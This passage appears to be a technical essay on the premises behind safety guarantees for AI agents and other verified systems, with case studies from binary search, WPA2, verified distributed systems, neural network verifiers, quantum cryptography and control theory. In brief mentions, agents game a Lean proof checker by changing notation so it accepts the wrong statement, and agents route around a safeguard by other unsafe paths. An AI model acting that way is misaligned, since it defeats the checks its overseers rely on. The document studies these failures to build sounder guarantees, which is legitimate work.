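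The compiler is one of these lower layers, and for Odersky and colleagues it is the main safeguard. They also have to trust some library code, because a programmer can exempt a module from safe mode's restrictions by marking it as safe. In the Airlock, the proof checker plays the same role, and it has to withstand proofs written by an adversary. Agents have already exploited a Lean submission system by changing its notation so that the checker accepted a proof of the wrong statement. The Airlock therefore has to construct the statement itself.

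Engineers can check these premises before choosing an agent, and need to recheck them only when the software or the services it uses change. This is an advantage over premises about an agent's error rate. But a single unprotected route to the payment service would let an agent exceed the €100 limit, and a more capable agent is more likely to find it. Kang and Kim argue that a safety proof moves the risk elsewhere, in this case from the agent to the software around it.

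### Harms that rules over actions can describe

Even if every premise holds, the €100 limit allows a thousand refunds of €99, which cost the shop €99,000. The daily limit of €5,000 stops the agent after 50 of these refunds, but the agent can pay another 50 each day, which adds up to about €1.8 million in a year. The shop could also require that the total refunded for an order never exceed what the customer paid. Software can enforce all these rules because they depend only on amounts and records.

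None of them determines whether a refund was deserved. The shop could add a rule that the warehouse must record the return of the goods before a refund. The gate can check that the record exists, but not whether the parcel contained the goods.

If a customer sends a photograph to show that a vase arrived broken, someone has to judge it. Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint an expert, which can be a language model with a fixed prompt, and treat its recorded verdict as true. The proof guarantees that the agent pays only after a favourable verdict. But the verdict can be wrong, so the shop again needs an error rate and the assumptions behind it. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that a hotel could write its description to get a good rating, and a customer could similarly choose a photograph to get a favourable verdict.

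| Harm | Rule that software can enforce | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays out too much in a day | Reserved payments stay within a daily limit | Whether each customer deserved the money |
| Bank details reach an outsider | Only pure functions can read them | Leaks through timing |
| The agent refunds goods that nobody returned | The warehouse must have recorded a return | Whether the record is true |
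| The agent misleads a customer | Messages go only to approved recipients | Whether the message is true |
| The agent refuses a deserved refund | None of the limits above | Whether the customer ever gets the money |

Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their guarantee because these depend on the meaning of what the agent writes. A rule that can stop a message from reaching someone can't ensure that the message is honest.

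Payment limits don't prevent harm from inaction, such as failing to pay a deserved refund, because a gate that refuses every request obeys all of them. A deadline in the contract can partly address this. If the travel agency's agent has not finished after 30 days, the Airlock ends the contract and starts returning the fee it was holding for the agency. The Airlock can't guarantee that the payment provider completes the transfer or that the family gets its trip.

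People can also forget a rule that would have been easy to state. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not that their dates and destinations match. Every booking could come with a valid proof and the trip would still be useless. They suggest that another AI agent could search for such cases before the parties sign, and show the family, for example, a flight to one city with a hotel in another.

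## Valid proofs with false premises: five earlier cases

The guarantees for gates and contracts depend on premises about software, services and hardware. In other fields, valid proofs have relied on similar premises that turned out to be false. Five well-documented cases, from a single line of code to the detectors in a quantum cryptography system, show how people noticed the false premise and what they did about it.

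### A midpoint that overflows

Binary search finds a number in a sorted list by looking at the middle element and discarding the half that cannot contain the number. Jon Bentley proved a version of it correct in *Programming Pearls* (1986), and also tested it. Twenty years later, Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that Bentley's program had a bug, and so did the version Bloch himself had written for Java's standard library. The fault is in the line that finds the middle:

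`int mid = (low + high) / 2;`

According to Bentley, this line computes the average of the two positions, rounded down. That is true of mathematical integers, but a Java `int` cannot exceed 2,147,483,647 (2³¹ − 1), and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number.

Suppose the list has 1,600,000,001 elements, numbered from 0. The search first checks element 800,000,000. If the target is larger than that element, the search continues with low = 800,000,001 and high = 1,600,000,000. Their sum, 2,400,000,001, wraps round to −1,894,967,295, so `mid` becomes −947,483,647 instead of 1,200,000,000. No element has a negative position, so the Java program stops with an error, while in C the result is unpredictable.

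The bug affects only lists of about a billion elements or more, which were inconceivable in the 1980s. It stayed in Java's library for about nine years, until it broke someone's program and Sun, the company behind Java, received a report. One of Bloch's repairs computes `low + (high - low) / 2`. Since `low` is never negative, no intermediate result exceeds `high`, so the line now gives the true average for every pair of positions the search can reach, and the rest of the proof needs no change.

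Bloch's first repair for the language C was faulty. It added the two numbers and then converted the sum to a type with a larger range, which relied on C giving a particular result when the sum was too large for an ordinary integer. The C standard does not define that result. Four days after Bloch's article, *Binary Searches and Mergesorts Still Broken?* (2006) objected that he had missed the root of the problem. In 2008, after an engineer at Nokia wrote to him, Bloch changed the line to convert both numbers before adding them.

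### A key installed twice

When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 security standard, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on an encryption key. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) gives a formal proof for this handshake. Such proofs establish that the key stays secret and that no outsider can impersonate the phone or the access point. Other researchers had proved the encryption secure, provided that the sender never uses the same counter value twice with the same key. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) lists both results among the reasons WPA2 appeared secure, along with the fact that for more than a decade the only known attacks relied on guessing the password.

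Neither proof covered the installation of the key, when the phone starts using it and sets the counter to zero. Because wireless messages can get lost, the access point repeats its third message if it receives no reply. Most phones and computers reinstalled the same key each time that message arrived, which restarted the counter and made the premise of the encryption proof false. Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed in 2017 that an attacker could exploit this to read traffic without learning the key. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a cryptographer's blog post, asks how the attack was missed despite the formal proof. The attack was possible even though both theorems were true, because the handshake proof did not guarantee the premise that the encryption proof needed.

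Vanhoef found the flaw by reading code while checking some claims about the operating system OpenBSD for another paper. He came to the function call that installs the key and wondered what would happen if the system ran it twice. A test could also have shown what happens, because a lost message can cause a second installation without any attacker.

The obvious repair is to install each key only once, but this was hard to ensure. Vanhoef and Piessens supported their first countermeasures with informal arguments, and IEEE, which is responsible for the standard, adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found new attacks that bypassed both.

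Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, then built the first mathematical model detailed enough to include these attacks. It covers repeated messages, key installation and a sleep mode that had seemed irrelevant to security. It also lets the attacker exploit a reused counter value, whereas such models traditionally treat encryption as unbreakable. Without countermeasures, the known attacks appear in the model, which is good evidence that it no longer leaves out the relevant behaviour. They proved that the keys stay secret when some of the later countermeasures are added. The proof covers the protocol's design, so it applies to a manufacturer's software only if that software follows the design.

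### Sixteen bugs around verified code

A distributed system runs on several computers that have to agree on their data even if messages get lost or a computer crashes. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three such systems with machine-checked proofs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code and documentation, and ran the systems while test software interfered with the network and the disk. They found 16 bugs:

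- **Eleven were in the shim layer,** the software through which the verified code uses the network, the disk and memory.
- **Three were in the verification tools,** such as the program that runs the proof checker and reports its result.
- **Two were in specifications.**

The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, although they spent more than eight months on a search that included them. They counted 12 protocol bugs in a year of reports on four unverified systems. Those systems are much larger and have far more users, so the totals are not comparable, but finding none in the verified protocols still suggests that the proofs prevented the kind of error they were meant to rule out.

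Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its shim layer used UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated old update could overwrite a newer one, and a user could then see the reply to a request but not the request itself. Chapar's developers correctly answered that their guarantee holds if the communication properties in their formal model hold, but their own shim layer did not provide those properties.

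One of the Verdi bugs crashed code generated from the verified program. When a server has been offline, another server lists the requests the first one missed, using a function that calls itself once for each request. With more than 500,000 missed requests, the function ran out of stack memory, the limited space a computer sets aside for such calls. The proof did not cover stack memory, so it could not rule out this crash. Fonseca and colleagues thought the bug would be hard to fix.

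The tools and specifications could also give false assurance. IronFleet's build program reported success when the prover had crashed, so it accepted even a program that asserted a falsehood. The researchers also changed seven lines of IronFleet to make a version that could carry out a repeated request twice and still passed verification. The developers agreed that the specification allowed this but did not consider it a bug, and they added a comment to the code to make the limit clear.

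The faulty parts typically had only a few hundred lines of code, compared with tens of thousands in each full system. The researchers therefore wrote tests aimed only at these parts, and the tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components, and the researchers found no shim-layer bugs in it. All three systems were research prototypes, so these results are weak evidence about commercial products.

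### Exact proofs for networks that round

A neural network that classifies images is robust at a particular image if it gives the same label to every image within a set distance of it. Programs called verifiers try to prove this. Many treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴.

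Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for false proofs that result from this difference. They took images that the verifier MIPVerify had certified and darkened them until MIPVerify could only just certify them. Each darkened image then had a nearby image, within the permitted distance, on which two labels were so close to tied that rounding could decide between them. Jia and Rinard made tiny random changes to that nearby image until the network's label changed.

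They tried this on 64 images with five implementations of the same type of calculation, and found a counterexample in 82 of the 320 cases. The implementations do the arithmetic in different ways, so their rounding errors differ. The one with the largest errors failed on half the images. The darkened images were artificial, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports counterexamples for unaltered test images too.

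Rounding also allows someone to hide behaviour from a verifier. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks with a component that computes a sum like the one above. The result depends on the precision of the arithmetic and switches the rest of the network between right and wrong answers. One such network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Every verifier they tested missed a switch of this kind. Some of these verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, but they do so to bound the exact result, while the deployed network computes a rounded one.

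In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a formally verified certifier that used exact arithmetic. Its developers had written that its answers hold only if the network also uses exact arithmetic. For three ordinary networks, Murray's search found false certificates only at distances of about two millionths or less, and none at the distances people would normally ask about, 0.14 to 0.3.

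He then altered one network by adding a million to the output of each neuron in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, but in floating-point arithmetic the large numbers cause large rounding errors. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false.

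Murray's repair adds the rounding error to the theorem. The original certifier approves an image if the score of the winning label exceeds every other score by more than Lε, where ε is the distance and L limits how fast this lead can change. Murray requires

lead > Lε + R,

where R is a proved bound on the effect of rounding at every image within that distance. For a network that reads handwritten digits, this reduces the share of test images that are both certified and correctly classified from 95.40% to 95.17%. For a network that recognises objects in colour photographs, the share falls from 35.95% to 16.96%, or to 27.52% if engineers first measure the rounding errors. For the manipulated networks, the new certifier approves nothing.

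The new theorem still assumes that the computer follows standard rounding rules, which some specialised chips do not. Many well-known verifiers still assume exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) instead verifies the code that carries out the network's calculations. Large language models have billions of parameters, but according to Murray, the paper's test problems go up to networks with 170,000, and existing tools solve few of them.

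### Detectors under an attacker's control

Quantum key distribution lets two people agree on a secret key by sending single photons. In a common version, the sender encodes each bit in one of two ways, chosen at random, and the receiver chooses at random between two matching measurements. They later compare their choices and keep the bits where they agree. An eavesdropper who measures every photon and sends on a replacement has to guess which measurement to use, and wrong guesses make about a quarter of the kept bits disagree. Security proofs turn the measured error rate into a limit on what any eavesdropper can know, whatever their equipment.

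These quantum cryptography proofs assumed that an eavesdropper cannot control when the receiver's detectors respond. Lydersen, Wiechers and colleagues (2010), in *Hacking Commercial Quantum Cryptography Systems by Tailored Bright Illumination*, showed that this premise was false for two commercial systems. Under strong light, the detectors stopped responding to single photons and registered only pulses above a certain brightness. The eavesdropper could then send pulses that registered only if the receiver had chosen the same measurement as the eavesdropper. The receiver's bits then matched the eavesdropper's, so the attack could not be detected from the error rate.

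ID Quantique, which made one of the systems, responded by trying to make the premise true. It varied the sensitivity of its detectors at random so that a detector under outside control would give unexpected results. Anqi Huang and colleagues tested this defence in 2016 and found that a modified attack could defeat it.

Lo, Curty and Qi removed the premise instead, in *Measurement-Device-Independent Quantum Key Distribution* (2012). Both people now send photons to a station between them, which measures the photons in pairs and announces the results. Each result shows whether their bits are equal or opposite, but not what the bits are. They can compare a sample of their bits to check whether the announcements are accurate enough. The proof allows the eavesdropper to own the station, so it holds however the detectors behave. The Airlock's proof similarly treats an AI agent as a component that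 may do anything. The 2012 protocol usually produces keys more slowly, because two photons have to arrive together, and it still needs a premise about the light sources.

### How the false premises came to light

| Case | False premise | Had anyone written it down? | How people discovered the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | The line always computes the average | Yes, but without the limit on its size | A user's program broke |
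| WPA2 | Each key is installed once | No | Reading code, then an attack |
| Distributed systems | The network, disk and memory meet the proof's expectations | In part: Chapar's network, but not Verdi's stack memory | Reading and testing |
| Neural networks | The network calculates exactly | Seldom at first | A search for counterexamples |
| Quantum keys | An eavesdropper cannot control the detectors | Yes, as part of the detector model | An attack on the equipment |

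Testing could have exposed all of these premises as false, even though checking the proofs again would not have. The tests often required much less effort than testing the whole system. In 1986, anyone could have run the faulty line on two large numbers, although nobody could have searched a list of a billion elements. A tester could have sent a phone the third handshake message twice, or shone a bright light at a detector. The difficulty was thinking of the test, which was easier for Knight and Leveson because independence was already a named premise and they could design their experiment with 27 programs around it.

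A written premise can still be false, though writing it down makes such a test more likely. Chapar's developers stated what their proof needed from the network, then used a network that did not provide it. Similarly, stability proofs in adaptive control stated conditions that real machines did not meet. In both cases, someone still had to check the written premise against the equipment.

How much a false premise matters also depends on who chooses the inputs. Bentley's program worked on every list anyone had in 1986, and Murray's ordinary networks gave no known false certificates at normal distances. An attacker looks for exceptions, however rare, and can sometimes create them, as with the altered network weights. The guarantees for WPA2 and quantum keys existed only to protect against attackers, so a single exception defeated each guarantee.

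These five cases are known because the premises failed, so they cannot show how often valid proofs have false premises.

### seL4's list of assumptions

The developers of seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, publish their premises alongside their theorem. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues already did so in the abstract of *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), which says that the proof assumes a correct compiler, correct assembly code and correct hardware. The project's website has a longer list, which includes these premises:

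- The hardware works as specified, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The parts of the kernel written in assembly language, about 600 lines in 2009, are correct.
- The start-up code, about 1,200 lines, leaves the kernel in the state where the proof begins.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are either switched off or under the control of trusted software.

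An engineer can see from each entry in the list what to examine. Someone can review 600 lines of assembly code, and a company that uses seL4 can find out which of its devices write directly to memory. The developers can also work on removing premises from the list. In 2013, Sewell, Myreen and Klein published a method for proving that the compiled kernel matches its C code, so on some processors the proof no longer depends on the compiler being correct.

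The website also states that the proof of confidentiality does not cover leaks through timing. In January 2018, researchers published Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that use timing to read protected memory on many common processors. Anyone who had read the list could tell that seL4's theorem did not rule them out. But such a list can include only the premises its writers have thought of, and before 2017 a list for WPA2 would probably not have mentioned how often a phone installs its key.

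## What control theory learned about wrong models

Control engineers design the automatic regulation of aircraft, ovens and power plants. They partly account for effects that nobody thought to list as premises by including a limit on the total size of those effects in the theorem. They adopted this approach after finding that controllers with valid proofs could make a machine unstable.

### A stable model of an unstable oven

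Feedback means measuring a result and using the measurement to correct it. Suppose a controller measures how far an oven is from its target temperature and changes the heating in proportion. The gain k is the size of the correction per degree of error. The loop is stable if the deviation caused by a disturbance, such as opening the door, dies out, and unstable if the corrections make it grow.

Let x be the deviation, u the change in heating, and measure time in minutes. A simple model of the oven is

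dx/dt = −x + u,

which control engineers abbreviate to 1/(s + 1), where s stands for taking the rate of change. With the correction u = −kx, this becomes dx/dt = −(1 + k)x. The deviation therefore shrinks for every k > 0, and a higher gain makes it shrink faster.

A real heater takes time to warm up, and a thermometer takes time to respond. If each adds a lag of a tenth of a minute, the oven becomes 1/((s + 1)(0.1s + 1)²). Deviations now behave like e^(st), where s is any solution of (s + 1)(0.1s + 1)² + k = 0, or

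0.01s³ + 0.21s² + 1.2s + (1 + k) = 0.

They die out if every solution has a negative real part. For a cubic equation with positive coefficients, the Routh condition is that the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the product of the outer two:

0.21 × 1.2 > 0.01 × (1 + k).

The loop is therefore stable only for k below 24.2. At higher gains, the corrections arrive so late that they add to the swings they were meant to stop.

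| Gain k | Deviation in the simple model | Deviation in the oven with two lags |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Halves in 6.9 seconds | Halves in 16 seconds |
| 20 | Halves in 2.0 seconds | Halves in 105 seconds |
| 30 | Halves in 1.3 seconds | Doubles in 86 seconds |

The lags are easy to overlook. If an engineer turns up the heating without feedback and records the temperature, the two descriptions never differ by more than 15% of the final rise. Gevers, Bombois and colleagues argue in *Identification and Validation for Robust Control* that engineers can judge a model's quality only in relation to its purpose, and have to design the validation experiment for that purpose too. Here the purpose is fast control, so the engineer should vary the heating quickly. The model's error is 13% of the swing it predicts when the heating varies over a ten-minute cycle, but 115% over a half-minute cycle.

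### Optimal for the model

In the 1970s, many engineers designed controllers by a method called LQG, which minimises the average penalty for deviations and corrections when the noise is Gaussian. An LQG controller combines a Kalman filter, which estimates the machine's state from noisy measurements, with a rule that calculates the correction from that estimate. Engineers knew that the rule alone, with perfect measurements, tolerates large errors in the model. It keeps the machine stable even if the actuator (the motor or valve that carries out the correction) is only slightly more than half as strong as modelled, or many times stronger.

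The full abstract of *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) is "There are none," meaning that no margin is guaranteed once the filter is included.

His counterexample is a machine with two state variables. The designer chooses a penalty q on deviations and an assumed disturbance strength σ. Let m be the actuator's real strength divided by its strength in the model, and let f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). The loop can be stable only if

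1 + (1 − m)df > 0,

so m has to be below 1 + 1/(df). With q and σ both equal to 1, an actuator 6% stronger than the model assumes makes the loop unstable. With both equal to 1,000, an extra 0.1% is enough. Another condition sets a similar limit for actuators that are too weak. Engineers had often raised these settings in the hope of making a controller less sensitive to errors.

Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of each design. He also suggested designing the filter as if there were extra noise, which makes the filter less than optimal for the model but can recover much of the lost margin.

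### Controllers that adjust themselves

An adaptive controller changes its own gains as it runs, which is useful when the designer doesn't know the machine's properties. By 1980, researchers had proved several such controllers stable. Their proofs assumed that the designer knows the machine's relative degree, which for machines like the oven is the number of lags between a command and its effect. It is 1 for the simple oven and 3 for the oven with two extra lags. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) argued in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that this assumption is unrealistic, because every physical machine has fast effects that its model leaves out.

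They simulated the machine

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The designer's model includes the first factor but omits the second, which reacts about 15 times as fast. With a fixed feedback gain k, the Routh condition is 31 × 259 > 229 + 458k, so the loop is stable up to a gain of about 17. The adaptive controller's gain started at 0.65, well below that limit.

Rohrs and colleagues gave the controller a constant target and added a small, regular oscillation to the machine's output. The output appeared to settle with a small, constant error, but the gain kept drifting, and after several hundred seconds the loop became unstable. The controller adjusts its gain by multiplying the error by the measured output and adding up the results. The oscillation appears in both, so their product has a nonzero average and the sum keeps growing. A weaker oscillation only delays the failure. At half the strength,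 the failure takes four times as long, so the controller would appear to work in a short test.

Oscillations at 16.1 radians per second caused a much faster failure. At that frequency the machine's response is half a cycle late, and the adaptation reinforces the oscillation.

In a commentary published with the paper, Karl Johan Åström, a leading researcher in adaptive control, gave another explanation. A constant target provides enough information to determine only one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two. The two could drift along a curve of equally good combinations until the fast effects missing from the model made the loop unstable. Åström recommended varying the target slowly and by a large enough amount, or switching off the adaptation when the data carry too little information. Rohrs and colleagues warned that even with such variations, the controller may tolerate only extremely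 small modelling errors.

According to a timeline from the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021), researchers then developed modifications to counteract the instabilities, proved that errors stay bounded under bounded disturbances, and more recently designed adaptive controllers with guaranteed margins. Some modifications stop the adaptation when the error is no larger than the expected noise, and others keep the gains within a fixed range. The new theorems often guarantee only that the error stays within a limit, whereas the old ones guaranteed that it would vanish, and the designer has to supply a bound on the disturbance.

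### Putting the mismatch into the theorem

Robust control replaces the single model with a set of possible systems and proves that the controller works for all of them. To describe such a set for the oven, imagine varying the heating in a regular wave of frequency ω. The real temperature swing differs from the predicted one by some fraction of the prediction, and the engineer assumes that this fraction is at most W(ω). If the unknown part is stable by itself, the loop is stable for every system in the set when

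W(ω) × k/√(ω² + (1 + k)²) < 1

at every frequency. This is the small-gain condition. The second factor is the strength with which the modelled loop passes on a wave of that frequency. Each trip round the loop multiplies a disturbance by less than 1, so it dies out, as in the contraction argument about drift.

If the engineer knows only that all the lags and delays add up to at most 0.2 minutes, then W(ω) is 0.2ω, the product is always below 0.2k, and any gain up to 5 is safe. If the engineer also knows that the delay comes from two lags of at most 0.1 minutes each, a tighter W allows gains up to about 24. Without that extra knowledge, a gain of 24 could be unsafe, because the delay might be a single pure delay of 0.2 minutes, which would make the loop unstable at gains above 8.5.

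This theorem covers missing effects even if the engineer has not named them, which is an advantage over a list of premises. The effects only have to be small enough, but somebody has to show that they are.

### Data can refute the set but never confirm it

Smith and Doyle (1992), in *Model Validation*, turned this into a calculation. They take a record of a machine's inputs and outputs and check whether any combination of mismatch and noise within the assumed limits could have produced that record. If none could, the set of models is wrong.

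Suppose a change in heating should raise the oven's temperature by 20°, and the set allows a mismatch of 10% and a measurement error of 0.5°. The measured rise must then lie between 17.5° and 22.5°, so a rise of 23° refutes the set. A rise of 21° is consistent with the set, but it could come from a 5% mismatch with no measurement error, or from a 2.5% mismatch and an error of 0.5°. The difference matters because a mismatch can make this loop unstable, whereas noise added to a measurement cannot. A larger change in heating helps to separate the two explanations. If the predicted rise is 200° and the measured rise is 210°, measurement error can still account for only 0.5°, so the mismatch must be at least 4.75%.

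Smith and Dullerud point out in *Nonlinear Functional Characterizations of Uncertainty in Model Validation* that such a test gives a lower bound on the mismatch, but the small-gain condition needs an upper bound. Data that fit the set only "corroborate" it, in their word, because the next experiment may still refute it. If an experiment does refute it, the engineer can enlarge the set until the data fit, but the larger set may require a lower gain.

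Smith and Doyle also suggest repeating the calculation while the machine operates. If the smallest mismatch that explains the data rises slowly, the machine may be wearing out. A sudden jump suggests that a part has failed.

### A runtime check derived from the proof

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive a check of this kind from the safety proof and specify what happens when the check fails. Their main example is a tank that holds at most m litres. A controller measures the contents x at least once every ε seconds and sets a flow f between −1 and 1 litre per second. If the controller never chooses a flow above (m − x)/ε, the tank in the model cannot overflow before the next measurement, and so by induction it never overflows.

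To obtain the check, a theorem prover asks whether the model could have moved from the previous measured state to the present one. It simplifies this question until only arithmetic is left. Whatever it can prove in advance drops out, and the rest has to be checked at runtime. If x⁺ is the new content and t the time since the last measurement, the check is

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε,  x⁺ = x + ft,  0 ≤ t ≤ ε,  x ≥ 0,  x⁺ ≥ 0.

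As long as every pair of consecutive measurements passes, the safety theorem applies to the run so far, even if nobody has verified the software that chooses the flow.

ModelPlex uses three monitors, and a violation of any of them triggers an action that engineers have already proved safe in the model, such as draining the tank. Suppose a 10-litre tank contains 9 litres and the controller acts every two seconds:

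- The controller monitor examines each command before it reaches the valves. It rejects any flow above 0.5 litres per second.
- The model monitor compares each measurement with the previous one. If the flow was 0.25 and the tank now contains 9.8 litres instead of 9.5, the proof no longer applies to this tank.
- The prediction monitor allows for a deviation in advance. If the real flow can exceed the commanded flow by 0.1, a command of 0.5 could bring the tank to 10.2 litres, so this monitor rejects commands above 0.4.

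A monitor that checked only for an overflow would react too late, and one that required exact agreement with the model would trigger the safe action constantly. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add the expected sensor errors, clock drift and flow disturbances to the model and derive the check from the expanded model.

The guarantee still needs a bound on how far the system can deviate from the model between measurements. If a burst pipe adds five litres in two seconds, the tank overflows before any monitor can respond. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to verified programs that run on robot hardware. The safety of the whole system then depends only on whether the model of the physical surroundings is faithful, and monitors check this while the robot moves.

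A similar check would help the refund shop. The €2,500 gate had to allow for every transfer going out twice. If no refund exceeds €100 and the shop can read an up-to-date total from the bank before each one, it only has to leave room for the next refund to go out twice. On a day without duplicates, the agent can then pay out more than €4,800 of the €5,000 limit. If a transfer unexpectedly goes out three times and the shop then stops the agent, the loss is at most €5,100, compared with €7,500 under the gate.

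### Language model error as a disturbance

In their survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (September 2026), Du and Chan apply these ideas to language models that help control machines. They recommend using the language model as a slow supervisor that chooses settings, such as a target temperature, every few seconds or minutes. A fast conventional controller with a stability proof then implements them. Among the systems they reviewed, guarantees were strongest where a language model wrote control software that engineers verified before use, and weakest where it moved a robot directly. Hardly any of the studies analysed the stability of the complete loop.

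Du and Chan write the language model's choice as the ideal setting plus an error δ, and assume that

P(|δ| > ε) ≤ β(ε),

where β is a function that limits how often large errors occur. If the controller's output changes at most in proportion to its settings, a bounded error causes a bounded disturbance. The theory of input-to-state stability then limits the effect on the machine. In the simple oven with a gain of 9, an error in the target gives dx/dt = −10x + 9δ, so

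|x(t)| ≤ e^(−10t) × |x(0)| + 0.9 × (the largest |δ| so far).

If the language model is never more than 5° off, the oven ends up within 4.5° of the right temperature. Du and Chan call their general version "a design template, not a theorem". They concede that language model error is "not yet a bounded disturbance", because no current method provides the bound and a language model can be confident when it is wrong.

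Even a bound on δ is not enough for some kinds of setting. Suppose the language model chooses the gain and picks 30 instead of 20. The heating is then wrong by 10 times the deviation, so the error grows as the deviation grows, and the oven with two lags becomes unstable. Because this error arises inside the loop, treating it as outside noise would hide the instability.

The error may also depend on the oven's state, for example if unusual readings confuse the language model. Suppose its error in the target can reach 2° plus half the current deviation. In the long run, the largest deviation D satisfies D ≤ 0.9 × (0.5D + 2), so it is at most 3.3°. If the error can instead reach 2° plus 1.2 times the deviation, each trip round the loop can multiply the deviation by 1.08, and the small-gain argument gives no limit. Engineers could test for this dependence by disturbing the oven on purpose and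 measuring whether the language model's errors grow.

### Errors that are rare but large

Measuring δ requires knowing the ideal setting. A recipe gives one for an oven, but when an agent answers customers' emails, there is often no single ideal reply and no obvious unit for measuring how far a reply is from ideal.

Where δ is measurable, tests can show how often it exceeds 5°, but not how large the exceptions can be. Conformal prediction, which Du and Chan suggest as a source of bounds, has the same weakness, since a 95% margin allows the other 5% of errors to be of any size. The stability bound, however, depends on the largest error in the run. Suppose the language model sets the target once a minute and is off by more than 5° with probability 0.1%. The risk accumulates, as it does with small errors in a world model. If the errors are independent, there is a 76% chance that at least one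 of the day's 1,440 decisions is that far off.

An average can hide a rare, large error. If a language model is off by 200° in one of every thousand decisions and exact in the rest, its average error is 0.2°. A single 200° error can start a fire, even though the average is small enough for predicting the fuel bill.

Enforcing a bound is easier than estimating one. If the software accepts only targets between 170° and 190°, and the ideal target is in that range, the error cannot exceed 20° whatever the language model writes. As with the payment gate, we can get evidence for this bound by inspecting the software. But the language model can't choose 220° when a recipe calls for it. Du and Chan consider a filter between the language model and the machine indispensable.

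Engineers can also limit how long an error lasts. The controller keeps each target until the next one arrives, so a target set 100° too high for a minute would heat the simple oven by almost 90°. If a separate check restored the old target after one second, the rise would be about 14°. This works because an oven takes time to heat up. A payment or an email takes effect at once, so the check has to come before the action.

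## How to audit the premises of a guarantee

A company that wants to rely on a guarantee, whether for an oven controller or a refund agent, can examine it in four steps:

1. Restate the theorem with every premise, and say what its probabilities range over.
2. Sort the premises into those that the design enforces, those that data can test, those that a monitor can watch during operation, and those that nobody can check.
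3. Calculate how far the conclusion weakens if each premise fails.
4. Set the scope of the guarantee, and list the events that end it.

The auditor can use the third step to decide which premises to spend time on, because a false premise may change a bound by a factor of twenty or hardly change it.

### Writing out the whole claim

Bhardwaj and colleagues include a bound, its assumptions and its scope in each reliability certificate. For their four workers running Mistral Small, the bound is that all four succeed on at least 41.16% of missions, at 95% confidence. The only assumption is that the missions are i.i.d. The scope is the mix of missions, model versions and system layout tested. A bound from a fitted copula would also assume that the copula has the right form. The researchers calculate that bound only as a diagnostic and do not certify it.

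The claim also has to specify what each probability is conditioned on. In an example from the same paper, a single coin toss decides whether a system will succeed on every mission or fail on every mission, so before the toss each mission has a 50% chance of success. A monitor bets against the hypothesis that this chance is at most 50%, and issues a certificate when its money has grown twentyfold. In half of all cases the system keeps succeeding and receives the certificate after eight missions, even though the theorem limits the probability of a false certificate to 5%. The theorem is still correct, because it concerns the chance of success given all earlier results, which is 100% after the first success.

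A rate per action also differs from a rate per task. Dantas and Nowroozi describe a study of tool-using agents in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

Finding every premise is difficult because authors often leave some out. *AutoAssumption* (Sadalski, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite 89 published algorithms for making language models faster or smaller as proofs that Lean can check. Each proof forms a graph that links every theorem to the assumptions behind it. In one group of algorithms, a small model proposes several words and a large model checks them all at once. One version drops the assumption that the number of proposed words is fixed, and the graph shows that only the claim about efficiency depends on that assumption.

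Sadalski and colleagues use these graphs to invent better algorithms, but an auditor could use one to see which conclusions still hold when a premise fails. But the graph lists only the premises the proof uses. A graph of the WPA2 handshake proof would not have included key installation, because the proof did not cover it.

### Sorting the premises

A premise enforced by design is one that the system's builders make true, such as "no payment exceeds €100". The auditor checks it by inspecting the software and trying to get round it. The auditor also has to find out when the software intervenes. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish between denying an action before it runs and withholding its result afterwards. A vendor might advertise both as "enforcement", but only denying a payment in advance enforces the limit, and some agent frameworks offer no way to do this.

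Data can refute assumptions about error rates, independence and the Markov property more easily than confirm them. The auditor should also test the measuring software. An early version of Bhardwaj and colleagues' program interpreted a rule about personal data correctly when enforcing a contract, but treated the same rule as false when measuring compliance. The contract therefore had two compliance rates, and the program reported no error. Their current software also keeps a separate record of actions it could not evaluate. Counting these as successes would overstate the agent's reliability, and counting them as failures would understate it.

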